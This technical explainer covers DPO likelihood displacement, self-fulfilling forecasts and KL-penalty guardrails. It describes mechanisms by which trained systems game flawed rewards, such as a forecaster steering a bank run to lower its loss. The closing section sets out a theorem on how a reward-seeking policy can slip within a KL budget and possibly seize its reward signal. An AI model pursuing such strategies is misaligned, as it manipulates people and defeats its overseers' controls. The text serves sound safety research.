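L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, β is a positive constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss is still a negative log-likelihood, but of the rater's choices rather than the answers.

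The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it does not change if training multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor. The following example uses β = 1.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.693 |
| Possible result A | 64% | 4.8% | 31.2% | 0.095 |
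| Possible result B | 4% | 0.3% | 95.7% | 0.095 |

In both results, the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one has increased tenfold. But in result B, the preferred answer is ten times less likely than before, and the model nearly always gives an answer that no rater compared.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an even simpler case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. There are three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. Any model that treats these two answers equally has the lowest possible loss, even if it gives nearly all its probability to the third. They also trained a small network on a single preference pair using DPO and two related methods, and all three methods moved substantial probability to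 sequences not in the data.

Large falls also occur in language models. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium as it trained on 100 preference pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3. That of the rejected answers fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the loss kept improving. Developers normally use far fewer than a thousand passes, but the average for the preferred answers had already fallen by 33 nats after 100 passes.

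### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to as low as 1%, on average over ten runs, and sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained probability.

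DPO can lower the probability of the preferred word because a network computes all its logits from shared internal features. If training could change each logit separately, DPO would raise the preferred word's logit and lower the rejected one's, and the preferred word would always gain probability. But suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and increasing a shared feature h by 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2. Increasing h makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

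| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting logits | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting probabilities | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Logits after h rises by 2 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Probabilities after h rises by 2 | 27% | 0.5% | 73% |

With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127 nats while the model starts to output the opposite of what the rater preferred. The effect is strongest when the two answers are similar, because the difference between them then contains little of what they share, which in this example is the meaning "no".

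The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from each of two chat models and marked refusals as preferable to compliance. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a separate model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but it lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

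### When a falling likelihood is harmless

Likelihood displacement is often harmless, because the probability can move to answers that are just as good or better. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved models on many general tasks despite it.

Rafailov and colleagues explain why some decrease is to be expected. Developers usually fine-tune the model on the preferred answers before DPO, so these answers resemble draws from π_ref. For such draws,

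E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] = −KL(π_ref‖π)

which is never positive. Any change from the starting model therefore lowers the average log-probability of its own typical answers, including a change for the better. In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, quality first rose as the likelihood of the preferred answers fell, then declined once it had fallen too far.

### Adding back the log-likelihood

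The most direct guardrail adds ordinary log-likelihood training on the preferred answer:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

This extra term would be 3.22λ nats in result B above and 0.45λ in result A, so the two results no longer have the same loss. In the three-word example with λ = 1, training stops when "No" has a probability of about 77% and "Yes" about 18%. The extra term keeps "Yes" from approaching 100%, but "Yes" still becomes four times as likely as before.

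*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron used such a term. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but it does not generally improve quality. Shi and colleagues tested several weights for the term with three values of β and found that it made little difference when it did not change the likelihood of the preferred answers. When it did, a higher likelihood sometimes meant worse responses. Models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood recalled facts better but wrote less varied text, and the best overall results came from intermediate likelihoods.

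### Removing pairs that are too similar

Another guardrail removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from a simplified model of training:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the network's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. The score is high when the two sums point in similar directions and H⁺ is not much longer than H⁻. In training on groups of 512 answer pairs, groups with higher scores lowered the preferred answers' likelihood more, while groups with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall in likelihood.

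In the refusal experiment, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs with DPO raised refusal rates more than adding the log-likelihood term to DPO did. The drawback is that this discards 95% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

Better data can make such heavy filtering unnecessary. When the training data consisted of human-labeled responses from many different models, the preferred answers became more likely and the refusal rates did not drop. Pairs of refusals sampled from the same model give DPO little to learn from except small differences in wording.

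### Stopping early

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. With a small β, which lets the model move far from its starting point, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Stopping there avoids the later decline, but the DPO loss does not show when to stop, because neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking answer pairs was strongly related to summary quality.

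Shi and colleagues suggest watching the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens. As DPO lowers the likelihood of the preferred answers, this entropy first rises because the model's probability spreads over more alternatives. It later falls as other tokens become more probable than the preferred ones, and quality often peaked at about the time this fall began. For a related method with a different loss, the entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was a fall in the ten tokens' total probability. Developers therefore still need to judge sampled responses to confirm that either signal works for their training method.

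### Losses that protect the preferred answer

Likelihood displacement was still a problem in 2026. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a case where both answers in a preference pair lose probability to outputs the model was already confident in. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs where the answers are similar or the preference is unclear.

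Several new methods treat the preferred and rejected answers differently. *ACPO* (2026) applies most of the training pressure to the rejected answer. In its tests on models that process images and text, the log-ratio of the preferred answer under ordinary DPO rose at first but dropped markedly after about 1,000 steps. Under ACPO, it rose and stayed high, and the gap between the answers was slightly larger. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries replacing the KL divergence, the measure of distance from the original model from which DPO's loss is derived. Tests of the added log-likelihood term showed that protecting the preferred answer's likelihood does not by itself make responses better, so these methods also need tests of the text that the trained model writes.

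## Predictors that can influence what they predict

Rewarding a model for writing likely text led it to pad its answers with repetition. Similarly, a forecaster whose output affects the world can lower its loss by making the world more predictable. This breaks the fifth condition for trusting a low loss, because the model influences the data it is scored on.

### Why predictable outcomes lower the loss

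The expected log loss is the entropy of the outcome plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast. Ordinary training can lower only the divergence, but a system whose choices affect the outcome can also lower the entropy. For a truthful forecaster, the divergence is already zero, so better forecasting can't reduce the expected loss, but making the outcome more predictable can. For example, raising an event's probability from 50% to 99% lowers a truthful forecaster's expected loss from 0.693 nats to 0.056 nats.

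Entropy depends on how probable the outcomes are but not on what they are. A system that forecasts whether a factory will operate tomorrow therefore gains as much from making a shutdown 99% certain as from making normal operation 99% certain.

### The dark-room problem

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a version of this problem for years. Predictive processing theories hold that the brain's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting its own experience. In the best-known mathematical version, Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms keep their long-run surprise low, where surprise is minus the log-probability of what they sense. Critics object that these theories seem to imply that people should want to stay in a dark, silent room, because it contains almost no surprises.

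*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) points out that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, since it gets steadily worse until the person dies. Hunger therefore doesn't easily explain why minimising prediction error would make someone leave, and the theory can't simply assume a separate wish for food.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) replied in the form of a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They argued that surprise depends on the agent's own expectations. People do not expect to live in dark rooms, so being in one would surprise them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) expresses this as a difference between H[S], the entropy of the states an agent visits, and H[S|m], their long-run surprise given the agent's model m.

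For example, suppose an agent's model gives a probability of 1% to being in a dark room and divides the other 99% equally among 20 ordinary situations. If the agent stays in the room, the entropy of its states is zero, but its surprise is 4.6 nats at every moment. If it divides its time equally among the ordinary situations, the entropy rises to 3.0 nats, but its average surprise falls to 3.0 nats, so it does better outside the room.

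This works only while the model stays fixed. If the model learned from experience, its probability for the dark room would approach 100% after a long stay, and the surprise would fall towards zero. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that goals are predictions held with high precision, which makes them hard for evidence to change. Some of these predictions, such as those about the body's basic needs, are innate, while others come from habit or other people.

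Sun and Firestone object that such self-predictions could explain any behaviour. If people leave the room because they predict that they will, then they also dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and nothing could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people do unrewarded things because they reinforce themselves, a claim that Noam Chomsky criticised as empty.

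A short calculation supports their objection. Take any reward r(s) over a finite set of states and define a fixed prior

p(s) = exp(r(s)) / Σ exp(r(s′))

Then −log p(s) equals −r(s) plus a constant, so minimising surprise under this prior is the same as maximising the reward. The reply to the dark-room problem therefore works by moving the agent's goals into its prior. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise finds that the minimum of free energy depends on what the agent values if the prior contains preferences, and is otherwise purely a matter of fitting the world.

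Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give a different reply in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that minimising error in the long run requires curiosity, which leads the agent out of the room. But exploring reduces later errors only if the agent will keep encountering what it explored, and an agent that stays in the room has little left to learn. Sun and Firestone add that people also ride roller coasters and read poetry, and it is not clear that all such activities make life more predictable in the end.

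### Where minimising surprise produces useful behaviour

An engineer who wants useful behaviour from a surprise-minimising machine can put goals into a prior that experience does not overwrite. The alternative is to use the machine only where predictability and success happen to coincide. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested the second approach with surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. Their agent gets a higher reward for reaching states that resemble those it has already seen in the current episode:

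r(sₜ) = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

Here pₜ₋₁ is a density model fitted by maximum likelihood to the episode's earlier states. After each step, the algorithm adds the new state to the data and refits the model. The policy also receives the density model's parameters, so it can learn to accept some surprise now if that leads to more predictable states later.

The method worked in unstable environments, where disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, pieces keep falling, and the board fills up in ever-changing patterns unless the player clears rows, which keeps it in a familiar, nearly empty state. Rewarded only for predictability, the agent learned to play almost perfectly, as well as an agent trained on the actual penalty for losing. Agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and simulated humanoids fell less often at the edge of a cliff, on a treadmill, and on a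 pedestal while objects flew at them.

The agent could also learn to plan. In a maze with pursuers, it searched for the doors to a safe room, which meant more surprise at first and much less later. But it discovered this strategy only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

In a static environment, little happens unless the agent acts, so it can achieve low surprise by doing almost nothing. A delivery robot trained to minimise surprise, for example, might do best by never leaving its charger. To measure how static an environment is, Berseth and colleagues used two agents, one that minimised surprise and one that sought novelty. They compared the entropy of each agent's states with that of a random policy and added the two differences. The total was −10.4 for Tetris, where disorder grows by itself, and +14.3 for the Atari game Berzerk, where creating variety mostly takes deliberate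 action. Most Atari games lacked a clear negative total, and the researchers expected surprise minimisation to do poorly on them.

Adding the method's reward term to an ordinary reward also made learning faster when the task involved not falling or not dying. In another experiment, the researchers started the density model with a picture of a checkerboard pattern on a Tetris board, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble that pattern. This is an engineered version of Friston's reply, because the goal came from the prior. Berseth and colleagues also note that the behaviour depends strongly on what the agent observes. A robot rewarded only on its camera images, for instance, could do well by facing a blank wall.

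### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster without motors can still influence the world if people read its forecasts. Abram Demski explored this in a 2019 story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine trained to answer questions about the future. The people around it begin to worry that it will give self-fulfilling answers.

Demski gave a simple example in the comments on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), a response to the story. A person often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then often does what it predicts. The machine settles on the predictions that work best as suggestions, which makes the person's behaviour more regular and therefore easier to predict. Together they arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts, although neither is deliberately looking for them.

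In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for such cases, called performative prediction. When developers deploy a model with parameters θ, they change the distribution D(θ) of the data on which they will judge it:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single data point z. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima et al., 2026) gives the examples of prices that alter demand and spam filters that alter spammers' behaviour. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. A stable model may not be optimal, because another model might produce data that are easier to predict.

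*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applies this to probability forecasts. Let f(q) be the true chance of an event once people have read a forecast of q. The forecast is self-fulfilling if f(q) = q, which at least makes it accurate.

A strictly proper scoring rule does not guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for every such rule, there are cases with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast where a different forecast gets a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about f, the function from forecasts to outcome probabilities, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both self-fulfilling and best-scoring.

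### A forecast that causes a bank run

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With the log loss, this gives the following results.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected loss (nats) |
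|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.325 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 0.97 | 94% | 0.252 |

The forecast with the lowest loss is about 0.97. It overstates the true chance of a run and makes a run very likely, whereas a forecast of 0.1 would have kept the chance at 10%. Its loss is lower than that of a 0.9 forecast because it reduces the entropy of the outcome by 0.088 nats and adds only 0.015 nats of KL divergence. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss, although the bank would probably survive after the first and fail after the second.

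When there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the true chance responds to the forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a different scoring rule whose best forecast is as close to the truth as they like. But such a rule has to penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, and this disparity grows exponentially as the required accuracy increases. For more than two outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Under these rules, the forecaster also still prefers some self-fulfilling forecasts to others.

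### Does ordinary training create this incentive?

A low loss at 0.97 matters only if training can find it. For an event with two outcomes, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the forecast is

dL/dq = (q − f(q)) / (q(1 − q)) − f′(q) log(q/(1 − q))

The first term is the gradient with the outcomes held fixed. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome. (Hamaguchi and colleagues split the gradient of the performative loss in the same way for models in general.) At a self-fulfilling forecast the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if the forecast is one half or small changes to it don't affect the outcome. At 0.9 in the bank example, f′ is 0.64 and the second term is −1.41, so an optimiser that includes this term will push the forecast higher.

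Ordinary log-likelihood training uses only the first term. The optimiser treats the recorded outcomes as fixed and raises the probability the model assigns to them. Its updates don't account for how a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

This remains true if developers repeatedly retrain a forecaster on the outcomes that follow its published forecasts. Suppose each round sets the forecast to the frequency of runs in the previous round. A forecast of 0.5 then becomes 0.476 and keeps falling towards 0.1, while a forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.718 and keeps rising towards 0.9, so neither ends at 0.97. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradient descent with the outcomes held fixed settles on a nearby self-fulfilling forecast if forecasts around that point influence the outcome weakly enough. Holding the outcomes fixed removes the incentive to make the world predictable, but the forecast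 still influences the world, and a slightly different starting point can decide whether the bank has a run.

The distinction between the two terms explains much of the disagreement about the Predict-O-Matic. John_Maxwell argued that gradient descent only fits parameters to recorded situations and outcomes. Lukas Finnveden replied in a comment that if a model's predictions affect its later training data, training will favour a model that finds self-fulfilling forecasts, because those come true. He agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if developers trained the model only on data it could not affect and then froze it. Both points fit the bank example. Repeated retraining leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, but nothing in the updates favours a more predictable world over a less predictable one.

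Training on fixed data also doesn't determine how a model will behave once people act on its forecasts. The model may have learned how people react to forecasts in general, but John_Maxwell thinks it would have no special knowledge of its own next forecast. Another commenter, evhub, argues that training favours simple models, which would reuse their prediction machinery to represent themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a system that keeps adjusting its forecast to match a correct model of the world, including the forecast's effects. It could stop adjusting only at a self-fulfilling forecast.

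The way people use a model can lead to the same result. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell's follow-up, describes operators who keep asking the same question and getting different answers until the answer stops changing. Beam search could have a similar effect. If a model writes stories about a future that includes a highly trusted forecaster, it will treat stories in which the forecaster is wrong as improbable, so the search will drop them and keep only those in which the forecasts come true.

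Some training methods do use the second term. Reinforcement learning uses it if the reward is the log score of a published forecast, because the updates reinforce whichever forecasts were followed by high scores. Hamaguchi and colleagues estimate the second term deliberately, by deploying slightly altered models and measuring how the data change. This is the right approach for a shop setting its prices, which would lose money if it ignored the effect of higher prices on sales, but for the newspaper's forecaster the same term favours the bank run.

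### Selection that acts through the data

Selecting among models can create the incentive even if every model trains on the first term alone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using learners that could improve their results by changing their own future data.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a false prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by a little over 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step.

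Learners trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent almost never learned to make the false prediction. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When this was added with large populations, the learners often made the false prediction. The loss was the same, but the selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier false predictions.

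The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately and earns it a full point at the next step. The agent was trained to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect. Population-based training again often led it to cooperate instead. So did Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, even without selection among learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

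This can happen because an agent's successive moves tend to be the same. If it repeats its previous move with probability r, the average immediate reward is 0.5 − r for defecting and r − 1 for cooperating, so cooperating appears better whenever r is above 0.75. Yet defecting earns more whatever the previous move was. In these averages, the current move gets credit for reward that came from the previous move.

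Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Each article it promoted increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who were shown unappealing articles used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender learned to predict clicks accurately sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was low.

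The researchers built the opportunity for influence into all three simulations, so the results provide little evidence of how often real systems exploit such an opportunity. But similar selection steps are common in practice. A company that tries out several forecasters on its customers and keeps the one with the best record is selecting on data the forecasters may have influenced, even if it trained each one on a fixed data set.

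### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work tried to remove the forecast's influence altogether by having the system predict a world it cannot affect. The best-known design is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rorke described in 2017. It works as follows:

1. The system makes a forecast.
2. With a small probability ε, a random device hides the forecast before anyone reads it.
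3. If the forecast is hidden, the developers wait for the outcome and score the forecast. Otherwise people read it and the developers never score it.

Let U be the distribution of outcomes when nobody reads the forecast. The expected loss is

ε [H(U) + KL(U‖Q)]

Since U does not depend on the forecast Q, the best forecast is U. This holds even for reinforcement learning, because the second term of the gradient is now zero.

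The drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose the bank would then have a 20% chance of a run, so the oracle forecasts 0.2. If the newspaper publishes this, the true chance becomes f(0.2), or 15.8%, and readers see a wrong forecast.

The hiding must also be complete. If an operator looks at a hidden forecast, or another program acts on it, the outcome depends on the forecast again. The forecasts people read must not affect the outcomes used to score the hidden ones, or a system trained over many questions could use the visible forecasts to raise its score. Training data are also scarce, because with ε at 1% the developers can score only one forecast in a hundred. Some forecasts, such as a warning of an attack, would be dangerous to hide.

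John_Maxwell's follow-up suggests a version without the random device. Users ask the model what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast and those of any other very accurate forecasters. If they want to act on the answer, they ask what would happen if they took a particular action. This takes less effort, but it relies on the model being right about conditions that may never occur, and if they don't occur, nobody can check its answers against real outcomes.

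### Short-horizon training

Another guardrail is short-horizon training, which scores each forecast only on its own outcome. Suppose a false forecast adds 2 nats to today's loss but raises the chance of a daily event from 50% to 99% from tomorrow on. The expected loss then falls by 0.637 nats on each later day, so after four of those days the total reduction exceeds the 2 nats added. Short-horizon training removes the incentive to make the false forecast, provided nothing else in the process rewards the later reductions.

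It doesn't help with the bank, where a single forecast affects the outcome used to score it. Demski makes the same point in discussing the Predict-O-Matic, where the list of possible failures includes a machine that makes self-fulfilling forecasts on individual questions while still ignoring the future.

Giving later rewards no weight is not always enough, even for effects over time, as the Q-learning agent shows. Krueger and colleagues propose adding context swapping, which runs many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, so that a learner's influence benefits whichever learner comes next. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, with some exceptions when the population was small and selection frequent. In one such setting, up to 20% cooperation remained. Context swapping did not work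 well in the simulated recommender. It also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, which would be hard to arrange for readers who talk to one another or for customers of the same bank.

### Competing forecasters

Competition can reduce each forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a prediction market's forecast is nearly self-fulfilling when every trader has only a small weight. For example, if the newspaper publishes the average of n forecasts and scores each forecaster with the log loss, each one has only 1/n of the influence on the outcome, so the second term of its gradient is n times smaller. With 100 forecasters near 0.9, the published forecast exceeds the true chance of a run by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with more than 3 points for the single forecaster at 0.97.

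This depends on the forecasters being independent. If developers use 100 copies of one network and train the shared parameters by reinforcement learning on the results, any change to those parameters shifts all the forecasts together, and the second term returns at full strength. Even independent forecasters can settle near 0.9 as easily as near 0.1, so competition makes the forecast honest but doesn't protect the bank.

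A different design rewards each of two forecasters for having a lower loss than the other. Both face the same outcome distribution P, so the entropy cancels:

[H(P) + KL(P‖Q₁)] − [H(P) + KL(P‖Q₂)] = KL(P‖Q₁) − KL(P‖Q₂)

A forecaster no longer gains just by making the world more predictable. But if it knows more than its rival, it can gain by steering towards outcomes that the rival predicts badly. This guardrail therefore assumes that the two are about equally well informed. It also assumes that they do not collude.

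### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader remedy called Scientist AI, a non-agentic system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part, a world model, would generate theories to explain observed data. The other would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities that account for uncertainty about which theory is right. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

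If it worked as intended, such a system would avoid the second term of the gradient. It would learn the probability of an answer given a fixed body of observations, and its later outputs would not change that target. But the 2025 proposal describes a design, not a trained system, and the safety of a real system would depend on how developers train and select it. If they rewarded it for the accuracy of its published forecasts, or kept whichever version had the best record after publication, they would bring the incentive back.

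People would also still react to its answers. An honest forecast of 0.9 gives the bank a 90% chance of a run, whether or not the forecaster has any goals. Users could ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, but they would then face the same mismatch as with the counterfactual oracle. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an honest forecaster only where exactly one forecast is self-fulfilling and its outcome is acceptable. The bank example fails this test because it has three self-fulfilling forecasts.

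## Keeping an optimised policy close to a trusted one

The most common general guardrail against a flawed reward is the KL penalty, which keeps the optimised policy close to the base model. The base model imitates people, so developers hope that a policy close to it will behave much as people do, even where the reward is wrong.

### The penalty and its optimum

Let π₀ be the base model and r(x) the reward for an output x. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

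J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀), with x drawn from π

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that π₀ is often a model already fine-tuned on example answers. The reward usually arrives at the end of a response, while the penalty is spread over its tokens as β(log π − log π₀).

To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

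Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the terms with log π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*. π* multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward.

Suppose the base model produces a faulty output once in a million draws, and a flawed reward gives that output 10 points and everything else zero.

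| β | Probability of the faulty output | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 turns a rare fault into nearly the only output. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which a reward overrates only rare outputs. The reward looks accurate when developers test it on the base model's text, but strong optimisation makes the policy concentrate on those rare outputs.

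The formula also implies that two outputs with the same reward keep the relative probability they had in the base model. This can be harmful when a checker accepts both right and wrong answers. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had reduced the share of wrong answers among accepted ones by about 10 percentage points. Raising β to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

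### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training then approximates this posterior by minimising KL(π‖π*).

On this view, the penalty matters even when the reward is perfect, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. A model asked for stories would write the same one every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which reward training made text less fluent and less varied.

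The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, if the only requirement is that a model never curses, the target is the base model's distribution with all outputs that contain cursing removed. Developers can reach it without training by discarding each sample that contains cursing and drawing another. But the Bayesian reading does not make the reward accurate, and a posterior based on an inaccurate reward can be a bad policy.

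### What a small divergence guarantees

Making an event certain requires a divergence of at least log(1/p₀) nats from the base model, where p₀ is the event's probability under that model. A limit of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, and 20 nats is enough for one in 485 million. An event with zero probability under the base model stays impossible under any finite limit.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a limit on how far training with right-or-wrong rewards can move a policy from the base model. If training starts at the base model and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence between the two never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the share of answers the checker accepted at the start and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The probability of any fixed set of outputs, such as wrong answers that the checker accepts, can then change by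 at most √(KL/2).

With a = 0.5 and β = 25, the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, so the probability of accepted errors can rise by at most 10 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the divergence can reach 5 nats, and the second formula does not limit the change in that probability. Moya and colleagues stress that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not control the direction.

### Close to the imitator but far from the people

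These guarantees are relative to the base model, which only approximates the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the guardrail can fail because of this approximation. Likelihood training makes KL(people‖base model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖base model) small. Safety depends on KL(policy‖people), which can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

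Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 0.1%. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so likelihood training barely penalises the error. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. If pressing the button earns reward, a policy can press it every time with a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator.

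A careful imitator has to give such actions some probability. Its data can't establish for certain what people would do in a situation unlike any in the data, and if it gave an action zero probability and people then took that action, its loss would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues add that simple actions are especially hard to rule out, because a good predictor gives simple explanations more weight.

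### The theorem

The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that combines every computable way of predicting the data. It gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

The theorem applies when an event that a short program can recognise happens for the first time. For any target reward below the maximum, there is then a policy that reaches the target while its total divergence from the imitator over the whole future stays below a fixed limit. This limit depends on how long a program must be to specify the reward function, the event and the target reward, but not on how safely the people behaved or how much of their behaviour the imitator has seen.

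The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts the actions of a reward-seeking policy.
2. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
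4. When the event happens, programs that predict the reward-seeking policy therefore hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator gives that policy's actions at least this fraction of the probability the policy gives them, so the divergence is at most Δ log 2 nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, the weight would be about one in a million and the penalty would be at most 13.9 nats. A program that searches for good plans would probably be longer. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the penalty would be at most 693 nats, which is a lot for one conversation but very little for an agent that takes millions of actions.

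Most of the policy's divergence from the imitator comes from the switch to reward-seeking actions. After a few such actions, the imitator takes them as evidence of how the people it imitates behave and predicts more of the same, so continuing adds little divergence. The same updating error causes self-delusion, but here an optimiser can exploit it. The policy can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, then use its whole divergence budget at that moment.

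More training data helps very little. Even reaching a certain time step for the first time counts as an unprecedented event, and that event is simple when the step's number is easy to describe, as some large numbers are. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within the budget. Concluding that such a policy is harmful requires a further assumption, for example that the only way to get nearly maximal reward forever is to seize control of the reward signal. The agent would also have to be capable enough to find that strategy.

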